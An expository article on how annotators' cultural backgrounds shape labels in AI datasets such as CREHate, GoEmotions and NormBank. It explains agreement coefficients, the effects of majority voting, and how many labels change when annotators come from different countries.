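# Cultural bias in human-labelled AI datasets, and how much of a dataset to validate across cultures

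## What a label is and how culture enters it

Data annotation is the work of adding information to raw material, such as posts, photographs or recordings, so that developers can build or test an AI system with it. The people who do this are called annotators, and each unit they judge is called an item. An annotator may have to decide whether a comment is hateful, whether a chatbot's answer is polite, or whether a dinner guest has behaved badly. These judgements depend on social norms, which are a group's shared expectations about what people should or normally do in a situation. Norms vary between societies, and annotators often judge material from societies they have never lived in. Developers treat the annotators' answers, or labels, as correct when they train and test a system, so there is no obvious way to detect a mistake about a norm. A dataset is culturally biased when its labels systematically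 favour the norms of the people who labelled it.

Norms are hard for outsiders to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) warns against equating a norm with observable behaviour, and gives the case of the Ik, a group of hunter-gatherers. Because the Ik had a norm of sharing, when they were starving they hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. A visitor who saw only the behaviour might conclude that they had no such norm.

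### From a comment to a reference label

The labels in CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English-language posts, come from people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States, who marked posts as hate or non-hate (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*). One comment they labelled, from Singapore, asks whether married men are going to church to have gay sex now that Section 377A, the Singaporean law against sex between men, is gone.

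To collect posts, Lee and colleagues first asked Singaporean nationals who lived in Singapore and had spent most of their lives there which groups hate speech commonly targets and what words it uses. They used the answers to search Reddit and the YouTube channels of local news outlets, drew 300 comments at random, and had two local annotators give each a first label. They kept 150: 50 that neither annotator called hateful, 50 that one did and 50 that both did. They repeated this for three of the other countries and took the remaining 980 posts from an older, mostly American dataset. Culture has already shaped the dataset at this stage, because the keywords and platforms determine which posts can enter it.

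Next, each annotator had to spend at least 30 seconds on a page of written guidelines with definitions and examples of hate and non-hate speech. Lee and colleagues took the examples from posts that annotators in all five countries had labelled the same way in a pilot study. The examples are therefore clear, but they give little help with contested posts.

Lee and colleagues applied the same tests of nationality, residence and life history when they recruited their 1,061 annotators. An in-culture annotator is someone with long experience of living in the culture an item concerns. For the Section 377A comment, only the Singaporeans are in-culture annotators. Few builders of such datasets have taken this much care. Of the seven earlier toxic-language datasets that Lee and colleagues list for comparison, six do not report the annotators' country, and the seventh used annotators in the United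 States and Canada.

Each annotator then judged 15 posts, choosing "hate", "non-hate" or "I don't know". Lee and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who failed the attention checks. Some of these checks were posts on which every annotator so far had agreed. If the checks had been based on one country's labels, annotators elsewhere could have failed for sincerely disagreeing. The team gathered answers until every post had five votes of "hate" or "non-hate" from each country. This step excluded the "I don't know" answers, which made up about 3 to 7% of the raw total.

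The majority of the five votes became the country's label. A reference label is the single label a dataset gives as correct, usually decided by majority vote. Many papers call it the "gold label", but *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) uses "gold" for labels, often from experts, that researchers treat as the truth, and "silver" for the outcome of a vote. CREHate has five reference labels per post, one for each country, while most datasets have only one per item. A vote of three to two then produces the same label as a vote of five to nothing, and *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) points out that the true experts on an item may be outnumbered. In a pooled vote, two Singaporeans who know what Section 377A was would be outvoted by three people who had never heard of it.

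Developers put the reference label to three main uses.

- **Training.** A model adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the labels. Chatbots go through a version of this with preference data, in which annotators mark the better of two answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that major public preference datasets carry either one annotator's choice or one consensus label. Yet in two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, over 30% of the examples contain disagreement.
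- **Testing.** The labels become the answer key. When Lee and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on CREHate, it scored 80.6% against the American labels and 74.7% against the Singaporean ones, so its measured accuracy depended on whose key they used.
- **Filtering.** A platform can train a classifier on the labels and let it decide which comments stay up. If the label on the Section 377A comment is wrong, the classifier learns to make the same mistake on comments like it.

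### What agreement measures

Dataset builders can seldom check labels against the truth. As Harvey and colleagues observe, if the truth were available for every item, nobody would need annotators. Most quality control therefore relies on measuring how often annotators agree with one another.

Raw agreement misleads, because two people who guess will also agree some of the time. An agreement coefficient measures how far annotators agree beyond chance. The best-known ones share a general form:

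coefficient = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Here A_o is the observed agreement, the share of items on which the annotators gave the same label, and A_e is the agreement expected by chance. The denominator is the most that annotators could achieve beyond chance, and the numerator is what they did achieve. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information:

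| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **B: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two agree on 20 + 50 = 70 items, so A_o = 0.7. Annotator A chose "statement" 30% of the time and annotator B 40%, so by chance both would choose it on 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the items. For "request", this is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Adding these gives A_e = 0.54 and a coefficient of (0.7 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, well below the raw agreement of 0.7. The correction matters most when one category is rare. If both annotators put 95% of items in one category, they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so 90% agreement would be worse than chance.

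This version is Cohen's kappa, which applies to two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger groups in which every item has the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and graded scales. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) gives alpha as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which for simple categories is the same formula rearranged. Researchers often describe ranges of the coefficient as "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted.

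None of these numbers measures whether the labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio write that two witnesses "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". Suppose two annotators who know nothing of Chinese table manners mark every breach of etiquette in photographs of meals. They will agree that a guest with his feet on the table is breaching etiquette and that a bowl of rice with chopsticks standing upright in it is fine, and their kappa will be high. But *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists standing chopsticks upright in rice among the things a diner in China must not do, because the gesture evokes funerary ritual.

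Agreement within one group of annotators therefore needs to be supplemented by validation, a second, independent check of labels already assigned. Liang and colleagues did this on a small scale. They built a collection of 3,323 norms, each labelled as universal or specific to a culture, then had two annotators label 100 of them again from scratch. Those two agreed with a kappa of 0.78. Such a check can reveal only the mistakes that the checkers do not share with the first annotators, so two more people who have never eaten in China would approve the label on the photograph of the rice bowl.

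### Two ways an item can depend on culture

The rice bowl and the Section 377A comment both trip up outsiders, but for different reasons.

The meaning of upright chopsticks in rice in China is a matter of fact, so an annotator who marks the photograph as unremarkable has made an error that any well-informed person can correct, and one label is enough to hold the right answer. Whether the remark about married men and church is offensive is a matter of judgement. Everyone in Singapore may know what Section 377A was and still differ over whether the remark mocks churchgoers, mocks gay men or is merely a crude joke about the politics of repeal. The Singaporean annotators of CREHate were about 39% without religion, 27% Christian and 25% Buddhist, so they are unlikely to have all read it the same way. Their agreement across all posts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.34. Carelessness and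 unclear posts account for some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. *D3CODE* (2024), which collected judgements of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries, attributes much of the divergence on such questions to people's moral values and the norms around them. Where informed people differ like this, a single reference label can only record the view of whichever group had the majority among those who voted.

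Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) describe this difference statistically in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. In their basic model, an annotator's label equals the item's true value plus an error made up of the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing lapses such as fatigue. This model fits the chopsticks example, where adding annotators who know China will settle the meaning. For tasks like hate speech, the paper allows the true value itself to differ from one annotator to the next. Adding annotators for the church comment therefore gives a better estimate of how opinion divides, since the comment has no single true value.

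Both kinds are culture-dependent items, meaning items whose label requires knowledge of a particular culture, or that informed people from different cultures label differently. The two kinds can't be told apart in the finished dataset, because each item has a single label that some annotators may have voted against. Harvey and colleagues make a similar point about annotation problems in general, which often need different remedies even when they look alike in the results.

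Annotators can disagree about a real item both because some lack information and because they judge it differently. The five countries' votes on the Section 377A comment differed, which Lee and colleagues attributed to readers lacking the information they needed to understand the post. Some of that split may therefore come from not knowing the law, and it would be clear how much disagreement remained only after the law had been explained to every annotator.

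The wording of the guidelines also affects what a label records. An annotator asked "Is this offensive?" gives their own judgement, but one asked "Would most people in Singapore find this offensive?" must estimate a fact about Singapore, which even a Singaporean can get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what a person thinks people ought to do from what that person believes others think, and cites a study in which every landlord interviewed would rent to an unmarried couple but guessed that only half of other landlords would.

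Some items are culturally stable, meaning that informed people from all the cultures concerned would label them the same way. Liang and colleagues treat the ban on torture as binding everywhere, though they grant that reasonable people disagree about whether some borderline norms are universal.

### Country as a stand-in for culture

Recruitment platforms let researchers filter workers by country but not by culture, which is a large part of why "culture" in these studies so often means "country". Lee and colleagues say they align culture with nationality as a starting point. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) surveyed 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality as a proxy, which it describes as a practical way to cover many cultures at once. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 375 papers, found that builders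 of cultural datasets rely more on coarse proxies than on frameworks from social science. Language is another such proxy, but it is no use for a dataset like CREHate, where everyone writes English and the differences of interest are between English-speaking countries.

Using nationality as a proxy for culture is a simplification, because nations are political units and, as Zhou and colleagues note, not culturally homogeneous. Some builders use even coarser groupings. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises one benchmark for placing Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) suggests treating such proxies as a partial view of a culture, which seems about right. For example, a "Singaporean label" in CREHate is the majority view of five people who hold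 Singaporean nationality and have lived mostly in Singapore.

### Which labels to check

Checking labels across cultures is expensive, even when country is used as a rough proxy for culture. Collecting five votes per post from each of five countries takes 39,500 judgements for 1,580 posts, compared with 7,900 from one country. At the same rate, a dataset meant to serve the 21 countries in D3CODE would need 105 judgements per item.

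A dataset builder has to decide which labels to check, how many, and who should check them. Full validation means checking every item with annotators from every culture the dataset is meant to serve. Stable-only validation means checking only the items believed to be culturally stable, and dropping the rest or leaving them unchecked. Sampled validation means checking a random sample in which every item had a known, non-zero chance of selection. The choice depends largely on how many labels are wrong because the original annotators lacked knowledge, since annotators from the relevant culture can correct those. Where informed people disagree, these annotators can show whose view the label reflects, but the builder still has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

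## How annotators who do not know a norm produce biased labels

An annotator who does not know a norm may mislabel an item. How much of that error reaches the finished dataset depends on how its builders choose the material, write the guidelines, hire the annotators, decide which answers to allow and combine those answers into a reference label. GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,009 Reddit comments built at Google, is a good example of these stages because its builders recorded most of their choices.

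### Choosing the items and the annotators

For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) collected English-language comments from 482 Reddit forums and had annotators label each one with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". The team acknowledges that Reddit's users lean towards young men. These users write for readers who know the same jokes, politicians and sports teams. The team also balanced the mix of emotions using a pilot model trained on about 2,200 labelled comments that they had reviewed, so their own reading of emotion helped decide which comments were included.

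All 82 annotators were native English speakers from India. Three of them labelled each comment, and two more labelled it if no emotion had more than one vote. The annotators saw only the text, without the author's name or the forum it came from.

A vendor of data-labelling services has alleged that this pairing of annotators in India with comments centred on the United States led to many wrong labels. The vendor has a commercial interest in saying so, and Demszky and colleagues document less than it alleges. They confirm where the annotators came from and how little context they had. Their disclaimer lists the annotators' background among the biases that probably affect the labels and any model trained on them. But they don't break down the comments by country, and they didn't have anyone from another country relabel them, so they don't estimate how many labels are wrong for this reason.

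*GoEmotions* defends its choice of annotators in a footnote, citing a finding that Indian and American English speakers judge emotions along largely the same dimensions. That finding came from a study of tone of voice, so it's weak support for a task that involves written slang. *CULEMO* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. Its annotators, at least five native speakers from each of six countries, assigned emotions to 400 events. The Indian and German labels matched on only 29% of the events, the lowest figure for any pair of countries, while the best pairs reached 55%. This evidence is limited too, because labelling an event is a different task from interpreting a stranger's comment, and the annotators came from different language communities. Missing cultural knowledge clearly puts the GoEmotions labels at risk, but the extent of the harm to them is unknown.

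Guidelines can also pass on the assumptions of whoever wrote them. The best evidence comes from a related task, in which crowdworkers write test questions instead of labelling. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets made this way. On average, about 73% of the examples in the instructions shared a few obvious word patterns, and so did about 61% of what the workers produced. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", as did about 59% of the workers' questions. When the instructions for two of the datasets contained no examples, the patterns became much rarer, which suggests that the examples had caused them. The study did not test cultural assumptions, but an annotator who learns what hate speech is from a handful of American examples is in a similar position. The answer options matter too. *Bias in, Bias out* (Cui,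 Huang and Adel, 2025) points out that a choice between "positive", "negative" and "neutral" overlooks irony and ambivalence.

Annotators are usually chosen for price and convenience. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, trace the current approach to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose builders used about 49,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Companies have since moved much annotation to countries where labour is cheap, and they tend to treat the workers as interchangeable. Psychologists have long worried that their experiments rely on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Smart and colleagues suggest that annotation may have the reverse problem, with people from poorer countries judging material from rich ones.

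Recruiting annotators more widely takes effort. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) notes that most annotation platforms have limited cultural representation in their pools. Its recruiters aimed for at least 100 people per country but fell short in South Korea and Qatar. The *CULEMO* team could not find enough Amharic speakers on MTurk and had to recruit them locally.

### Misreading a reference

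In *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016) asked two professional linguists in India to relabel tweets and forum posts that Americans had already marked as sarcastic or sincere. The linguists had excellent English and more than 8,000 hours of experience annotating it. But they had to look up Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose end-of-life care became a national political fight, to make sense of a post that sarcastically praised what politicians had done for her. They also marked as sincere a tweet whose writer complained of working while the sun was out and added "#yay". Given India's temperatures, they were not sure a sunny day was pleasant.

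The two linguists agreed with each other more than either agreed with the Americans. On the tweets, their kappa was 0.69 with each other, and 0.52 and 0.51 with the American labels. On the forum posts, it was 0.70 with each other, and 0.57 and 0.29 with the American labels. One linguist matched the American label on 67% of the sarcastic forum posts and the other on 41%, while both matched it on about 90% or more of the sincere ones. But only 742 of the 5,854 forum posts were sarcastic, so both linguists more often saw sarcasm where the Americans saw none than missed sarcasm the Americans saw.

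This is thin evidence about nationality, since there were only two annotators, both women over 50, and they differed a good deal from each other. The mistakes also did limited harm when Joshi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each set of labels and tested it against the American ones. On tweets, the classifier scored 0.77 with the Indian training labels and 0.82 with the American ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference was not statistically significant.

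The American labels were themselves guesses about what a stranger meant. Abu Farha and Magdy (2022), in *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, had a more reliable answer key, because the people who wrote their 1,400 Arabic sentences had stated whether they were being sarcastic. Twenty-two native Arabic speakers then labelled the sentences. They generally did best on sentences in their own dialect or in Egyptian, which 21 of the 22 knew. There were exceptions, and only one annotator spoke a Gulf dialect. But since the key came from the writers, a label that differs from it is a mistake about what the writer intended rather than a difference of opinion.

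Abu Farha and Magdy also asked the annotators to name each sentence's dialect. The Egyptian speakers labelled more than half of the sentences from every other variety as Egyptian, including 58% of those in Levantine Arabic and 54% of those in the formal standard language. Speakers of the other dialects were less consistent in labelling other varieties as their own. Some of the Egyptians may have been careless, but many seem to have assumed that an unfamiliar sentence was in their own dialect.

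### Filling the gap with one's own norm

Annotators who apply a norm from their own culture may not notice that they are doing so, whereas an annotator who has never heard of Terri Schiavo knows that they are missing information. Huang and Yang (2023), in *Culturally Aware Natural Language Inference*, built a dataset called CALI to study this. They used a standard task in which annotators read a short text and judge whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither.

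Huang and Yang first collected norms that probably differ between the United States and India from research on tipping, dining, weddings, bargaining and politeness, from Wikipedia, and from online forums where people of different cultures meet. For comparison, they added norms that the two countries probably share. For most of the norms, ChatGPT drafted a text that involved the behaviour and several statements about it. Huang and Yang edited the drafts, chose three statements per text, and removed names and countries so that nothing indicated whose norms applied. This produced 900 texts and about 2,700 text-statement pairs.

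Huang and Yang then recruited 125 MTurk workers in the United States and 35 in India to label the pairs in the context of their own culture. The workers rated each pair on a five-point scale from "very likely false" to "very likely true". Huang and Yang converted these ratings into the three standard labels (the statement follows, is contradicted, or neither) and took a majority vote in each country. They dropped the 30% of pairs on which neither group reached 75% agreement. Among the pairs they analysed, the majority labels from the two countries differed about 30% of the time.

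Some of the texts show how an unstated norm changes the inference:

| Text | What the reader must infer | Norm in the US | Norm in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer leaves a tip | Whether the service was excellent | Tipping is customary | Tipping is optional |
| A boy hits a ball with a bat | Which game he is playing | Baseball is the usual game | Cricket is the usual game |
| Wash your hand and the spoon, as you eat the rice with "it" | What "it" is | People eat rice with a utensil | People eat rice with their hands |
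| Mona is the bride and Pia the bridesmaid, and "she" did not wear white | Who "she" is | Brides wear white | Brides traditionally wear vibrant colours |

The sentence about the bat comes from SNLI, a widely used dataset that Stanford researchers released in 2015. Under its reference label, a baseball game follows from the text, so an American assumption already counts as the correct answer.

Ordinary vagueness does not seem to explain the differences. Huang and Yang also tested 50 texts that were ambiguous for reasons unrelated to culture, and labels differed between the countries on only 10% of them. But they had looked for norms on which the countries differ, so the 30% figure does not show how often labels would differ on everyday text. Agreement within each country was also only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 among the Americans and 0.51 among the Indians for the judgement that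 a statement follows.

Neither group in CALI was wrong, because each was answering for its own culture. The same answers become errors when a builder applies them to texts from another culture. An Indian annotator who takes the tip in an American's restaurant review as a sign of delight misreads the reviewer, as does an American who thinks the tip in an Indian's review means nothing.

### Norms of the world, as described from the United States

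*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) collects about 155,000 social norms, all supplied by people in the United States, to record how norms depend on the situation. The researchers gave MTurk workers a setting and a behaviour, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asked when it would be expected, okay or unexpected. Workers answered by adding conditions about the people involved, their roles and the surroundings. For example, spitting is unexpected if the person is the dentist.

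Country was one of the available conditions and served as a proxy for regional culture, so a worker in the United States could record what people should do in Cambodia. In one case that Ziems and colleagues describe, one annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, and another marked it as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues attribute such disagreements to personal differences such as age, profession and worldview, but this one probably arose because the first annotator knew of the tradition of Pithi Srang Preah and the second did not.

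The project had unusually thorough quality control. Workers took a qualification test, then received 75 to 200 words of personal feedback on each trial task, and the team later audited random samples of their work. Median pay was $30 an hour. But the test covered the system of categories and how to combine conditions, and none of these checks would have shown whether a worker knew anything about Cambodia. When other people evaluated a sample of the finished entries, a majority judged only about half to be fully correct. That figure includes every kind of problem, and the evaluators could have rejected correct entries about countries they did not know.

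Ziems and colleagues say their annotators were all English speakers living in the United States in 2022, and they call for people from other cultures to extend the collection. NormBank is probably a reasonable source on what Americans expect at the dentist. Its entries on other countries are better read as American beliefs about those countries, unless someone from the country in question has checked them.

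### Annotators who cannot admit that they do not know

A guess looks the same as an informed answer in the finished dataset, so it matters whether annotators can say they are unsure. GoEmotions annotators were told to choose "neutral" if they were not certain that a comment expressed any emotion, and "neutral" made up 26% of all the emotion labels. Some of those comments are neutral and others may contain a joke the annotator missed, but they all have the same label. Annotators could also tick a checkbox for comments that were particularly hard to label, but they did so for only 1.6% of the comments.

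With a default like this, annotators who do not recognise an insult will tend to label it "neutral" or "non-hate". Their errors therefore go in one direction and do not cancel out as random errors might.

Annotators may have reasons not to choose "I don't know" even when it is an option. CREHate, a hate speech dataset by Lee and colleagues, offered it but warned workers that choosing it repeatedly could get their work rejected. The small share of "I don't know" answers may therefore understate how often annotators did not know the answer. *D3CODE* included the option "I don't understand this message" and found that men, and people aged 50 or younger, were generally less likely to choose it. These groups may have understood more of the messages, or they may have been less willing to admit when they did not.

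Asking annotators in advance what they know doesn't fully solve this. In the Arabic study, speakers of North African dialects who said they did not know Levantine Arabic detected sarcasm in it better than those who said they did. Abu Farha and Magdy suspect that some annotators were guessing or had misjudged their own familiarity. Smart and colleagues add that workers who depend on the income try to guess which answer the client wants, and that clients seldom give them a way to ask questions.

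### What majority voting does to rare knowledge

Builders usually collect several labels per item, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. This fails when most annotators lack the same piece of knowledge.

Suppose that 20% of a pool of annotators recognise a certain slur and always flag it, while the other 80% see nothing wrong with it. A builder draws five annotators at random and takes the majority vote. The post gets the right label only if at least three of the five recognise the slur:

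- Exactly three: 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.0512
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064
- All five: 0.2⁵ = 0.0003

These add up to 0.058, so the panel flags the slur about 6% of the time. A single annotator would have flagged it 20% of the time. Larger panels do even worse, as the middle column shows:

| Annotators on the panel | Chance of flagging if 20% recognise the slur | Chance of flagging if 60% recognise it |
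|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 11 | 1% | 75% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 83% |

Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, shows that a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. But if annotators who do not know a norm are more likely to choose the wrong label than the right one, adding more annotators from the same pool makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

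The calculation is simplified, but a more realistic assumption doesn't change the result much. If annotators who don't recognise the slur still flag one such post in ten for some other reason, the share of votes for flagging rises to 28%, still far below half. To get these posts labelled correctly, a dataset builder would have to recruit from a pool where most people know the word, or give more weight to annotators who have shown they know it.

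High agreement between annotators is also a misleading sign of quality here. In 33% of panels of five, nobody recognises the slur, so the vote for the wrong label is unanimous. In another 41%, one person flags it and the other four outvote them. If the builder keeps only posts on which at least four of the five annotators agree, about 74% of all posts are kept with the wrong label and fewer than 1% with the right one. Among the posts kept, about 1% have the right label, compared with 6% before filtering.

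Demszky and colleagues used such a filter when they trained their own models on GoEmotions. To reduce noise, they removed any emotion label that only one annotator had chosen. If one annotator in five understands a reference, a panel of three will contain exactly one such person 38% of the time, and the filter will delete that person's label. The GoEmotions release includes every annotator's individual answers, so other researchers can recover the removed labels.

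### When the people who know the words disagree

The slur in this calculation had a correct label that a minority knew. Slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and now uses among its own members to show solidarity or pride, are harder to label. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied three of them in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*: the n-word, the f-word for gay people and the b-word for women. They chose 100 posts for each slur and recruited 21 annotators, all from the communities concerned. Each annotator said whether they would want a moderation system to report a post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the community and then if the author did not.

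Annotators from the same community often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level, ranged from −0.06 to 0.25 on these two questions and did not exceed 0.33 on any question in the study. For the n-word and the f-word, annotators tended to be more willing to report a post when they imagined an outsider writing it. The posts gave no information about the author, so a single label per post would not have shown how the judgement depended on whether the author was an outsider.

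Chance and colleagues also compared the answers with scores from Perspective API, Google's automated tool for rating comments for toxicity and attacks on identity. For the n-word, the average gap between the tool's score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 when the author was an outsider and 0.42 when the author was Black. The tool's scores were therefore much closer to the community's judgement of outsiders than to its judgement of its own members. For the f-word, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.30 and 0.31, and for the b-word the scores were slightly closer to the community's judgement of members.

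Some of the largest gaps came from missing facts. One post with a high score was about smoking 20 cigarettes at once and used the British slang word for them. Another paraphrased a lyric by the rapper Noname. Any annotator who knew the slang or the song could correct those errors. Even community members sometimes lacked such knowledge. One took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" to refer to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. But Chance and colleagues' interviews with seven of the annotators suggest that much of the disagreement came from personal history with the word, so more information would not remove it. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so the exact coefficients deserve little weight. The results do suggest that hiring community members is not enough to produce one reliable label for this sort of item.

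The study had no outside annotators, so it can't show how outsiders would have read the same posts. Better evidence comes from 2019 work by Maarten Sap and colleagues on posts that resemble Black American English, which annotators tend to label as toxic too often. Smart and colleagues report that this bias disappeared when annotators were told that a post resembled the dialect. They suggest that the annotators may have understood the posts better, or may have changed their answers to avoid appearing racist.

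### Annotators or instructions

That experiment bears on a dispute over who is to blame for biased labels. *Discipline and Label* mainly argues that talk of "annotator bias" hides the power of the people who commission the work. Clients choose the categories, write the guidelines and decide which answers count as correct. Workers need the money and can seldom object. Smart and colleagues give the example of race and gender categories in image datasets. Clients often take these from official forms such as the census, and annotators must then apply them to photographs of strangers as if the categories were self-evident. On this view, the labels mostly reflect how the client sees society, and blaming the annotators directs attention to the people with the least control.

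Much of the evidence supports this. In GoEmotions, the researchers hired only in India, removed the context and made "neutral" the answer for anyone in doubt. In CREHate, the researchers threatened to reject work. Parmar and colleagues found that workers copy the patterns in the examples they see, and that the patterns fade when the examples are removed. In Sap's experiment, the answers changed when the people running the task gave annotators one extra piece of information, although the annotators' backgrounds had not changed.

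But instructions can't be the whole explanation. Huang and Yang gave the American and Indian workers the same task, and the labels still differed. The Arabic speakers all had the same questions too, and they generally did better on dialects they knew. NormBank's workers lived in the same country as many of the researchers, earned good money and received detailed feedback, yet one of them did not know how Cambodians celebrate the new year. Such gaps in knowledge occur even without poor pay or an imbalance of power, though both can make them more common and harder to report.

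Smart and colleagues partly accept this. They write that errors arise when an annotator's way of interpreting material does not match the material's social context, and they expect more misunderstanding the further the material is from the annotator's experience. Their case is strongest as a claim about responsibility, since the client decides whether to hire people who know the culture. It is less convincing as a claim about causes, and their paper is theoretical, bringing together other people's findings without testing the two explanations against each other. A direct test would give several versions of the instructions to annotators from several cultures and compare how much the instructions and the annotators' culture each changed the labels.

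Better instructions can give annotators context and let them answer "I don't know" without penalty. But instructions can explain a norm only if the person writing them already knows it. A guideline writer who has never heard of Pithi Srang Preah can't warn annotators about it, so someone familiar with Cambodia needs to check the label.

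## How much labels change with the annotators' culture

Asking someone who knows Cambodia to check labels is worthwhile only if it changes enough of them. To find out how many would change, researchers give the same items to annotators from several countries and compare their answers. The main studies cover hateful, offensive or unsafe language, so their figures may not apply to other tasks, such as judging table manners.

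### Five countries label the same posts

Each of CREHate's 1,580 posts has five reference labels, one per country. Lee and colleagues found that all five labels matched on 56.2% of the posts. On another 25.5%, one country's label differed from the other four, and the remaining 18% split three to two. On average, any two countries' labels matched on 78.8% of the posts. Agreement was highest between Australia and Britain, at 83.7%, and lowest between Singapore and South Africa, at 74.0%. Replacing one country's annotators with another's would therefore change roughly one label in five.

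Agreement was lower on local material. Pairs of countries agreed on 80.5% of the posts from the older, mostly American dataset, but on only 76.2% of the posts that Lee and colleagues had collected from the other four countries. Annotators were also more likely to admit that they could not judge posts from elsewhere. This table gives the average percentage of "I don't know" answers per post:

| Origin of post | Australian annotators | British | Singaporean | South African | American |
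|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.8 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Britain | 5.8 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Singapore | 8.8 | 10.4 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| South Africa | 14.0 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

On South African posts, Australians chose "I don't know" about three times as often as South Africans did. Americans hardly ever chose it, wherever the post came from. The Americans were all highly experienced MTurk workers, and Lee and colleagues suspect that such workers avoid the option.

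Two of the posts show different kinds of disagreement. One, from Australia, contains a derogatory short form of "Aboriginal". The Australian, British and South African labels were "hate", and the Singaporean and American labels were "non-hate", probably because many of those annotators did not recognise the word. The other post, from Singapore, complains that Malays have a "holier than thou" attitude. The Australian and British labels were "hate", and the Singaporean label was "non-hate". The Singaporean annotators knew who Malays are, so the countries may simply have judged the remark differently. But only about 5% of the Singaporean annotators were Muslim, as most Malays in Singapore are, so the panel that labelled the post "non-hate" may well have included no Malays.

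### How much of the difference is chance

Two panels of five people will disagree on some posts even if all ten come from the same town. Lee and colleagues therefore measured how often panels disagree when their members are chosen without regard to country. For each post, they drew two random groups of five from the 25 votes and found each group's majority label. They then counted how often the two labels matched across the dataset, and repeated this 100,000 times.

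The random groups matched on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. So about 19% of labels change when a builder redraws the panel at random, compared with about 21% when the new panel comes from a different country. Most of the label changes in CREHate would probably have happened without any difference in culture.

The effect was larger than average for some pairs of countries. Annotators from Singapore and South Africa agreed seven points less often than the random groups, a gap of more than eight standard deviations, which is far too large to be chance. Those from Singapore and Britain agreed about four points less often than the random groups, while those from Australia and Britain agreed almost three points more often.

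The test probably understates the effect of culture. Its random groups mix people from five countries, so some of their disagreement is cultural. Comparing two separate panels from the same country would give a better baseline. That would take ten annotators per country for each post, but Lee and colleagues had five.

Other features of the study could make the countries look more different than they are:

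- Lee and colleagues used a different recruitment platform for Singapore (Tictag) and for the United States (MTurk) than for the other three countries (Prolific). Some of what looks like a Singaporean effect may be a Tictag effect.
- About 73% of the South African annotators were in their twenties, compared with 3% of the Americans.
- Annotators in Singapore and South Africa agreed least among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 and 0.35, against 0.46 in the United States. A divided panel has a less stable majority, which lowers its agreement with every other country.
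- The guidelines told annotators to label posts from their cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would see them. This may have brought out national differences that a question about their own opinion would not.

Lee and colleagues also compared agreement with an index of cultural distance, based on national scores from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's surveys of work-related values. The correlation was −0.658, so countries further apart on the index tended to agree less. But the five countries make only ten pairs. The four pairs that include Singapore have distances between 2.2 and 3.8, and the other six are all below 0.5, so the correlation mostly reflects Singapore's difference from the rest. Among the four Singaporean pairs, Singapore and South Africa had the smallest distance but the lowest agreement of all.

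### Why the countries disagreed

The countries' labels differed on 692 posts. Two team members coded the likely reason for each disagreement in a random sample of 400, using a list from earlier research. Their initial codes agreed with a kappa of 0.56, and they resolved their differences by discussion. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, 37.5% to subjectivity, which covers personal bias, swearing and threats, and the remainder to missing information or careless annotation.

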